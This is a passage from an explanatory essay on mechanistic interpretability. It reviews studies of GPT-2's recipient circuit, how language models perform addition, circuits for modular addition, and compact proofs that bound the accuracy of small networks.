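|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| About the giver (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| About the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence does no harm in itself. What matters is that the recipient's name now occurs twice.

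These errors fall outside the problem boundary. The flower might go to someone else, but if the choice is between John and Mary, the passage determines the answer. A network that uses repetition to identify the giver would be expected to make these errors, so they support part of the existence claim but count against the correctness claim.

The errors support only part of the explanation, because GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in 76.6 per cent of these passages. The three-step algorithm would have no name left to output, so it would presumably do no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens here.

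### An isolated circuit that beats the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) looked at these successes more closely in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 prompts that mention the recipient once, 200 that mention the recipient twice and 200 that do so three times. The giver's name occurs twice in every prompt. They then measured the average logit difference of GPT-2 small and of Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit running alone.

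| Mentions of the recipient | GPT-2 small | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 |

With two mentions, GPT-2 small's score corresponds to odds of about eight to one in favour of the recipient. Nainani and colleagues say the model is right about 89 per cent of the time, though they seem to have converted the average score rather than counted right answers. Either way, the model is usually right in cases where the algorithm gives no answer.

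The isolated circuit does even better, and with three mentions it scores more than twice as high as the model. Nainani and colleagues show that this advantage comes from the way researchers isolate a circuit, so it isn't evidence that the circuit contains a robust solution that the rest of GPT-2 small interferes with.

Wang and colleagues included only the connections that mattered in their original sentences, where John is the only repeated name. The heads that detect repetition therefore receive input only from the second "John". Running the circuit alone replaces everything else with averages, so if Mary's name also occurs twice, that information never reaches the heads, and the circuit suppresses John every time. By choosing which connections to keep, the researchers have in effect marked John as the name to drop.

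Attention head 8.6 helps steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In the full model, it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John".

When Nainani and colleagues added ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's score with two mentions fell from 2.722 to 1.621, below the model's 2.118. Adding ten more for the third "Mary" lowered the score with three mentions from 3.174 to 0.974, compared with the model's 1.227. No new heads were necessary. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its parts, but the three-step description does not generalise, because the same heads now receive two competing signals about which name to suppress and the description includes no way to choose between them.

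GPT-2 small and the enlarged circuit both do better when the recipient's name comes first in the passage, so the choice seems to depend partly on name order. Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues think it helps determine which name the later heads suppress. Whether "Mary and John" or "John and Mary" went to the park doesn't affect who receives the flower, so this effect suggests a shortcut rather than ambiguity in the passage. Two of the other steering heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the giver even in the full model. They may be why GPT-2 small usually gets the answer right, but it isn't known how they distinguish the giver from the recipient.

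Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the recipient circuit rates the evidence at the computational level as "Weak" because nobody has tested whether naming the recipient is the right description of the problem, or only a special case of keeping track of whom a text refers to. The errors on repeated names justify the same rating more directly. They also make the website's better rating for the year circuit hard to defend. With both circuits, GPT-2 small makes errors on sentences that have clear answers, because it relies on a cue that happened to work in the sentences researchers used to find the circuits.

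Passages that repeat both names are probably not rare in ordinary text. Writers name a story's main characters repeatedly, so by the time one of them gives something to another, both names will usually have occurred several times. Sentences in which only the giver's name has come up twice may be unusual. If repeating both names were rare, someone could defend the recipient circuit, like the year circuit, as a good way to predict ordinary text.

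## What if a network gets the answer by many partial rules?

Much of the difficulty with both GPT-2 circuits was deciding which answers were right. Addition avoids that problem, because 36 + 59 is 95 in any context, but researchers disagree about how language models add. None of the main accounts resembles the column-by-column method that schools teach. According to one, models use many rules that each narrow down the answer, with no overall method.

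### A rule for each neuron

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. It used bare problems such as "226 – 68 =", with numbers up to 300. These models read each number and give each answer as a single token, so they can't work through a problem digit by digit.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers swapped in signals from other problems. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and perceptrons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, and it needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of those later layers.

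Nikankin and colleagues then looked at which problems activate each neuron and which numbers the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in the last layer fires for sums of roughly 240 to 270, and the ten numbers whose likelihood it raises most are 250 to 259. Another, in layer 17, fires for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Others respond to a particular digit or to two equal numbers. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule.

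They also knocked out all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and generally fell less on other problems. Knocking out neurons from several rules that apply to the same problem did much more damage than knocking out the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

The standard for matching neurons to rules was loose. A neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated it most fit the rule, and the researchers had many ranges, divisors and digit patterns to choose from. The early catalogues of children's subtraction bugs had a similar weakness. But the knockout results would be hard to explain if the researchers had only read the rules into the data.

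### How the rules settle one sum

Take 132 + 122, which is 254. Suppose three rules apply, and each gives one point to every number it allows:

- The sum is between 250 and 259.
- Both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by five, so the sum leaves a remainder of 4 and must end in 4 or 9.
- Both numbers are even, so the sum is even.

The first two are simplified versions of the neurons described above.

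| Candidate | Between 250 and 259 | Ends in 4 or 9 | Even | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 256 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 244 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule picks out 254, but only 254 gets three points. If any rule is missing, the others don't determine the answer. Without the rule about even numbers, 254 ties with 259, and without the rule about the range, it ties with every other number that ends in 4.

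The rules can also fail when all of them are present, because real neurons don't give whole points. Suppose the rule about even numbers gives 254 only 0.2 of a point, while an unrelated neuron gives 259 0.3. Then 259 wins by 2.3 to 2.2.

Llama3-8B's errors looked more like this second kind. Nikankin and colleagues compared a small sample of problems, 50 that it got right and 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had found the circuit using only problems that the model got right, so other parts of the network may contribute to its mistakes.

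### Adding by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a much tidier account of some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent.

In their account, a model represents a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on four dials, which come full circle every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. This takes nine values:

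a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As a number increases, its position moves along a line and round a circle, tracing a helix, or corkscrew shape, so the researchers call this a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by both amounts. Each step on the ten-position dial is 36 degrees, so for 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216 degrees and the 9 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is position 5. On the hundred-position dial, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4, which add up to 342 degrees, or position 95. Earlier researchers had found this method in small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition on a single dial.

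Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted its representation of the right one, which raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. When they inserted only the best-fitting helix, the score still rose by 7.21, even though the helix uses only nine values, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J's residual stream.

They also traced the steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. Perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, but they suspect that the perceptrons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

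The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one position on the five-number dial would look the same as a neuron with a rule about remainders after division by five. The disagreement is about whether such neurons are parts of one algorithm. The evidence that they are is fairly good for GPT-J, where replacing the inputs to the most important neurons with a formula based on the helices preserved about 75 per cent of those neurons' performance. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explained less, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. Nikankin and colleagues did their most detailed analysis on a closely related Llama model, so both studies may be right about the model they examined most closely.

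### A rough total and an exact last digit

In 2025, Anthropic described an intermediate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of steps uses approximate values to estimate the sum at about 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

A rough estimate and the correct last digit are enough to find the exact sum if the estimate is less than 5 away from it. Different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so every other number with that last digit is more than 5 away from the estimate, and the nearest one is the true sum. For example, if the true sum is 95 and the estimate is 92, the candidates 85, 95 and 105 are 7, 3 and 13 away, so choosing the nearest gives 95. If the estimate were 89, the nearest candidate would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10.

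When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 per cent. The dials help to explain these errors. Numbers that differ by ten, such as 85, 95 and 105, have the same positions on the dials for 2, 5 and 10, so only the hundred-position dial and the overall size distinguish them.

GPT-J may give answers that are ten too low because it fails to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by checking whether these errors came mostly from sums whose final digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant difference from other errors and concluded that GPT-J has trouble reading the answer from the helix. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a non-significant result is weaker evidence than their claim to have falsified the carrying explanation implies.

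### Right answers inside wrong ones

A model can contain information about the correct sum and still give the wrong answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) showed this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. On about 320,000 sums with totals below 1,000, the model gave 3,329 wrong answers, all but one with the wrong hundreds digit.

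The researchers trained *probes*, which are small classifiers used to predict a fact from a network's internal values. One probe predicted the first digit that Gemma would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, both were right more than 90 per cent of the time on a set that mixed right and wrong answers. Detectors built from such probes predicted whether Gemma was about to make a mistake, also with over 90 per cent accuracy. Without further training, they were about 85 per cent accurate on steps in word problems.

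A probe might learn to add the two numbers itself. Sun and colleagues found that probes could identify the numbers almost perfectly by layer 5, but could not reliably identify the correct answer until much later layers. This suggests that the network does most of the addition. The researchers think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information about the correct answer than reading a clean copy of it from Gemma.

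The detectors would also be less useful in practice than their accuracy suggests, because half of the test cases were errors, whereas Gemma gets only about 1 per cent of ordinary three-digit sums wrong. In 10,000 such sums, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but raise about 495 false alarms, so only one warning in six would be genuine. Even when the researchers prompted Gemma to redo the steps that a detector had flagged, it corrected at most 11.8 per cent of the real mistakes.

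### Carries that only just happen

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for errors in models that write one digit at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. A model that writes from left to right has to compute the carry into each column before it has written the columns to the right.

The researchers suggest that the model estimates this as a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the digits to the right of the hundreds column form 23, 92 and 36, which add up to 151. Dividing by 100 gives a potential of 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A slightly noisy estimate would still round down to 1. But in 134 + 251 + 117, the same columns add up to 102, so the potential is 1.02. A small underestimate could then lose the carry and turn 502 into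 402.

Let δ be the fractional part of the potential and σ the typical size of the noise. Then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that normally distributed noise exceeds x standard deviations. The best fit to Qwen's errors was σ = 0.05. At that noise level, the chance of error is close to zero for a potential of 1.51, about 2 per cent for 1.10 and about 34 per cent for 1.02. The real errors showed this pattern, rising sharply near whole numbers and falling between them. The formula explained about 80 per cent of the variation.

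Wen and colleagues also took examples with the same column total and pushed the model's final internal state towards a higher or lower carry. The output digit changed, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was near a threshold. In another test, they used probes to read the column total and the carry, then recalculated the digit from these readings. The result was right 86.7 per cent of the time. Supplying the true column total raised this to 90.5 per cent, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0 per cent, so misread carries were the main source of error.

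These errors are a good example of a resource limit that a researcher has named and measured, with a single noise level for all inputs. They support the existence claim that Qwen estimates a continuous carry. But they lie outside the problem boundary, because a sum with a carry that only just happens still has one correct answer, such as 502 for 134 + 251 + 117. Qwen wrote the wrong digit about 14 per cent of the time, which is too often to ignore.

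### Long sums in larger models

Larger models made similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version still made occasional mistakes when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result. The study did not look inside the models.

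Two kinds of error made up 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9 per cent of Opus 4.1's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a *close carry* error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a *misalignment* error, the model shifts one number sideways, as if 555,555 + 123,456 were 5,555,550 + 123,456.

Close carry errors seemed to occur almost independently. If a model has a chance p of failing at each close carry, it handles n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With p = 0.02, the model would get 74 per cent of such sums right. The same method can therefore look reliable on short problems and fail often on long ones.

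Errors from misaligned digit groups are harder to dismiss as noise. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a number of any other length ends in a shorter group. Nothing in arithmetic makes 60-digit numbers easier to add than 59-digit ones. These errors reflect how the model reads numbers, but they still count against the claim that it has the right method for adding them.

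### Small networks trained only to add

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examined a one-layer network trained only on addition. The network worked on the digits of the answer in parallel, using slightly different methods for different positions. This procedure was much more orderly than a bag of heuristics, but it could not pass a carry along a long chain of columns.

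The sum 44,445 + 55,555 shows the difficulty. The rightmost column adds up to 10 and the other four to 9 each, so a single carry from the rightmost column changes every digit and makes the answer 100,000. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the potential for the first digit is exactly 1.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this flaw, because a chain this long turns up only about once in 22,000 sums. If the digits are random, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, and the final column produces a carry 45 per cent of the time. Someone who knows how the network handles carries can write such a sum immediately. In later work with Clement Neo, Quirke and Barez trained networks with more layers, which could follow these chains.

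This is the best argument for studying the mechanism even when the specification is beyond dispute. Understanding the first network showed where to look for errors, though not that the network was correct, and those errors led to a better design.

### Can a collection of rules be the right solution?

A procedure made of many partial rules can still be correct. Combining a rough total with an exact last digit gives the correct sum as long as the estimate stays within its error limit. A bag of heuristics would also be correct if the right answer always got the highest score. Conversely, a network could follow the school method step by step and still get sums wrong because it loses track of carries.

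The language models in these studies don't meet that standard, but some come close over a limited range. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent of sums below 100 + 100 right. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested every such sum, so the error rate for their prompt is exact, not estimated from a sample. Whether 2 per cent is acceptable depends on the use. Accuracy can also change greatly with the range of numbers and the wording of the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of these sums right when the prompt included an instruction to output only a number. It got 23 per cent right when Nikankin and colleagues tested it with larger numbers and no instruction.

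The range also matters because the school method works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule about sums between 250 and 259 doesn't help with 4,812 + 3,377. A collection of such rules can be a correct solution for adding small numbers but not for addition in general. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read one digit at a time may work differently.

A more radical response is to stop looking for a neat function. Connectionists, who explain thought in terms of networks of simple connected units, have long argued that rules may only approximate what such networks do. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs without a stored rule for adding "-ed", using the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. If the connectionists are right, the most accurate description of a network may be the network itself,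 and a researcher who insists on a neat function may be describing something that isn't there. Nikankin and colleagues could not match 9 per cent of the important neurons to any rule, which is at least consistent with this view.

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) accept much of this argument but not its conclusion. They are mainly concerned with whether logic and grammar describe what happens in the human mind. They argue that modern networks show rule-like behaviour without clearly containing rules, so such behaviour is weak evidence about the underlying process. But the rules can still describe the *problem* that the system solves, at Marr's computational level. If a network closely approximates a system of rules, that helps to explain why it behaves as it does. They add that these networks learned from data that systems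 of rules produced, including language, computer code and mathematics.

This reply is convincing for addition. The people and machines that write sums in text mostly get them right, so training rewards a network for adding correctly. That explains why neurons for ranges, remainders and final digits should occur together and support the same number, which would look like a coincidence if we only had a list of the neurons.

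The ideal function explains much less about the mistakes. Addition doesn't explain why answers are wrong by ten, or why accuracy rises at every third length. Those patterns come from the dials, the noisy carries and the tokenizer. A procedure can also approximate the right function without being correct. The boy who wrote down the digit he should have carried was right whenever a sum needed no carrying, and nobody could explain his answers without mentioning addition, but he still needed to learn a different procedure.

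## Can correctness be proved when the problem is fully specified?

We can check a neural network on every possible sum in addition modulo 113, but we can't check a language model on every ordinary sum, because the numbers can be of any length. Modular addition works like ordinary addition except that the numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and we subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. Each pair of numbers has exactly one right answer, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs.

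Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs. It memorised them early on, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to answer the other pairs correctly too. By the end of training, its total loss on the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs was about 0.002, which is too low for it to have got any of them wrong. A single wrong answer would add at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, because the right answer would have had a probability of at most a half.

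The specification here is a complete table of answers. It matches the designers' intention, the training objective and the data, so there is no doubt that the network's answers are correct.

### Why the cosines peak at the right answer

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by turning dials, as Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for larger language models. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network then uses standard identities to combine the two positions into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For each candidate answer c, it uses another identity to turn back by wc:

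cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

It does this at five frequencies and adds the results:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the score is 5. If c is wrong, 113 does not divide a + b − c. It doesn't divide k either, and since 113 is prime, it can't divide the product k(a + b − c). So no angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is below 1, and the score is below 5.

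By this argument, a single frequency would be enough if the network calculated perfectly. But some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, as the figures for 70 + 60 show.

| Frequency | 17 (right) | 9 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

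At frequency 14, the candidates 9 and 1 are almost as good as 17. Frequency 35 rules out 9, and frequency 52 counts heavily against 1. No other wrong answer scores above 2.59, so the right answer leads by 2.41. The score depends only on how far c is from the right answer, which means that the lead is the same for all 12,769 pairs. (The trained network gives some frequencies more weight than others, so its own figures differ a little.)

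The derivation proves that the procedure is right, and the loss shows that the network's answers are right, but neither shows that the network gets its answers by following the procedure. That claim still needs evidence here, whereas with GPT-2's circuits for years and recipients it was better supported than the claim that the procedure was right.

### What does knowing the mechanism add?

Nanda and colleagues gathered good evidence. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the perceptron, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent.

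This analysis helps explain how the network learned, though it isn't needed to check whether the network adds correctly, which the table of answers has already settled. Nanda and colleagues tracked throughout training how well the network would do if it used only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve while performance on unseen pairs was still flat, so the general method was forming well before any test of the answers could detect it. Performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly at the end, as the network lost what it had memorised.

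An explanation may also make it possible to prove claims about networks that have too many inputs to check one by one. How much it helps depends on how complete it is, and researchers have several times revised their explanation of how networks do modular addition.

### From clocks to pizzas and beyond

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the "clock" and found another method, the "pizza", in a network whose attention heads always gave both numbers the same weight.

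On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 from the centre. The point halfway between 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 lies on the line through 2 and 8. A network can therefore average the two positions and work out the sum from the line the average falls on.

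The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A clock network with three circles reached 100 per cent.

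Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that earlier work had described what goes into the perceptron and what comes out, but not how it gets from one to the other. They found that the neurons in a pizza network approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

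with φ running once round the circle. ReLU is the operation that each neuron performs, which replaces negative values with zero.

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in this supposed pizza network's output, while the pizza formula explained 86 per cent. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also have a weak second frequency, double their main one. Numbers that are opposite on the main circle land in the same place on the doubled circle, so the second frequency helps where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they played no significant part in the final predictions.

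*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron is active only when the answer lies in a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the groups for different frequencies share only the right answer.

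They also proved how many frequencies a network needs for a comfortable lead. With n numbers and m frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. Doubling n adds only about half a frequency. This fits the small numbers of frequencies researchers had found. But McCracken and colleagues could not explain why networks with a learned representation of the inputs, or with extra layers, use only a few frequencies when simpler ones use all of them. They also don't know how many neurons each frequency needs.

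*The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, still describes modular addition as fully reverse-engineered. The paper studies modular multiplication, which had seemed to require a messier method that used every frequency. It attributes this appearance to the researchers' choice of analysis. If we write each number as a power of a fixed base, multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, and in those terms the network uses only a few frequencies. So the method a network appears to use can depend on the mathematics researchers use to analyze it.

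None of these revisions changed a single answer. The networks were adding correctly throughout, while the accounts of how they did it kept changing.

### Is this case complete?

The site Mechanistic Validity gives this study its highest grade. According to the site, the algorithm accounts for all of the model's computation, leaves no unexplained variance and effectively rules out alternatives.

The original study does not support this. The cosines left 5 per cent of the variation in the output scores unexplained, 79 neurons did not fit the formula well, and it was still unknown how the perceptron carried out its step. The evidence still favours the clock algorithm for this network, but the discovery of the pizza algorithm in very similar networks shows that there was an alternative nobody had yet thought of.

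The site also claims that each frequency serves only its own input pairs, so removing one damages only those pairs. This conflicts with the algorithm it describes, because every frequency in the sum of cosines contributes to the score for every pair. If we remove frequency 52, the correct answer scores 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 3.24. The lead falls from 2.41 to 0.76 for every one of the 12,769 pairs, and all the answers are still correct.

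For the same reason, turning a frequency down would not reduce accuracy at all in the ideal algorithm, so accuracy could not fall in proportion, as the site reports it does. A real network is less exact, so a smaller lead makes it less confident and could cause some mistakes. Pizza networks come closer to the site's description, because a frequency contributes little to pairs that are nearly opposite on its circle. But its contribution varies gradually, and the network still uses several frequencies for most pairs.

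The top grade is reasonable for the claim that the network computes the right function, but it is too generous for the explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Checking every input soon becomes impractical. There are about 16.8 million sequences of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether an explanation of how a network works could reduce the amount of checking.

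Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to name the largest of four numbers. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Each has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 52 gets about 12 times as much as 50.

Their proofs have two parts. A program reads a network's weights and calculates a number, and a mathematical argument shows that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy.

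The researchers use the explanation to decide which cases the program can skip or combine. If the explanation is wrong, the number the program returns should be low, but it can't be false. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the worst value that part could take. An ordinary ablation shows what typically happens but provides no guarantee.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Four of them show the range:

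| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one path through the network crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second strategy uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of different smaller numbers can do no more harm than repeated copies of the worst of them. The program therefore only checks lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about four million times less work than checking every possible list, and the proved accuracy falls by less than five percentage points.

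The third strategy also uses the finding that the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. The program assumes that each of these numbers does as much harm as the worst of them, so it no longer checks them one by one. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16 and lowers the bound to 70.2 per cent.

The networks are equally accurate in every row, so a low bound means only that the program could not prove more with the computation it was allowed. The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose attention came closer to a pure preference for larger numbers. This relationship was fairly loose, but it makes the bound a useful test of an explanation. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

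### Why small errors add up

When a network has many small unexplained parts, a proof that assumes the worst case can fail even if the network almost never makes a mistake. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points, and 100 unexplained parts can each shift the lead by up to 0.2 in either direction. If they all shift it the wrong way, the lead falls by 20 points and the answer is wrong, so the program can't certify it. But if the shifts are independent and uniformly distributed, their total will typically be only about 1.2, far too small to change the answer.

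Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network, where the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. A simple approximation of the product was very accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors would combine in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made it useless.

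A better explanation would help if it showed why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason, because what the explanation leaves out is noise. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behavior, which would make this approach easier to extend to larger networks but would give up the guarantee.

Yip and colleagues had similar trouble with modular addition. Because the curve they had found can't be steeper than 2, they could bound how far each rectangle departs from it without running the network on any input. This proved that the perceptron's error was at most 48 to 70 per cent of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency, but the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. Some rectangles overshoot and others undershoot, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for the cancellation in their bound.

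### Two explanations, two very different bounds

A proof can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

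One earlier team proposed that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Another proposed that the neurons respond to families of shuffles, such as all those that move the second object to fifth place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use these two explanations as an example of ones that seem valid but are inconsistent with each other.

Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that includes observations from both. They then built a verifier from it in four steps:

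1. Use the explanation to construct an ideal network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the ideal network.
3. Work out the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 8 points in the ideal network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 5, the real network's answer must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 9, that input doesn't count towards the bound. As with the sum of cosines, the ideal network's scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so one check covers all 14,400 inputs.

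Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. A verifier based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but it proved nothing for roughly half. A verifier based on the families of shuffles proved nothing for any of them.

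When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that 45 of the networks did not fit the new explanation, which they might not have noticed otherwise. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. They also repeated the earlier team's ablation-style experiments on a network for which the account based on families could not be true. The results still supported that account, so those experiments could not have exposed the mistake.

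A high bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than a bound of zero is against it, because turning an informal account into a program involves many choices. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic about the rival account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method favours explanations that are simple as well as accurate. Jaburi worked on both papers, but the point is sound, since an explanation as complicated as the network saves no work.

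### Bounds estimated from samples

A cheaper option is to test a random sample of inputs and estimate how often an explanation fails. Palumbo and colleagues do this with four axioms, each of which an explanation has to satisfy except on a small fraction ε of inputs. They divide both the network and the explanation into matching steps and translate between the network's numbers and the explanation's symbols. Two axioms compare internal states and two compare final answers:

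| | Use the explanation for every step so far | Use the explanation for one step only |
|---|---|---|
| Does it predict the network's internal state? | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
| Does the final answer stay the same if it replaces the network's own steps? | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |

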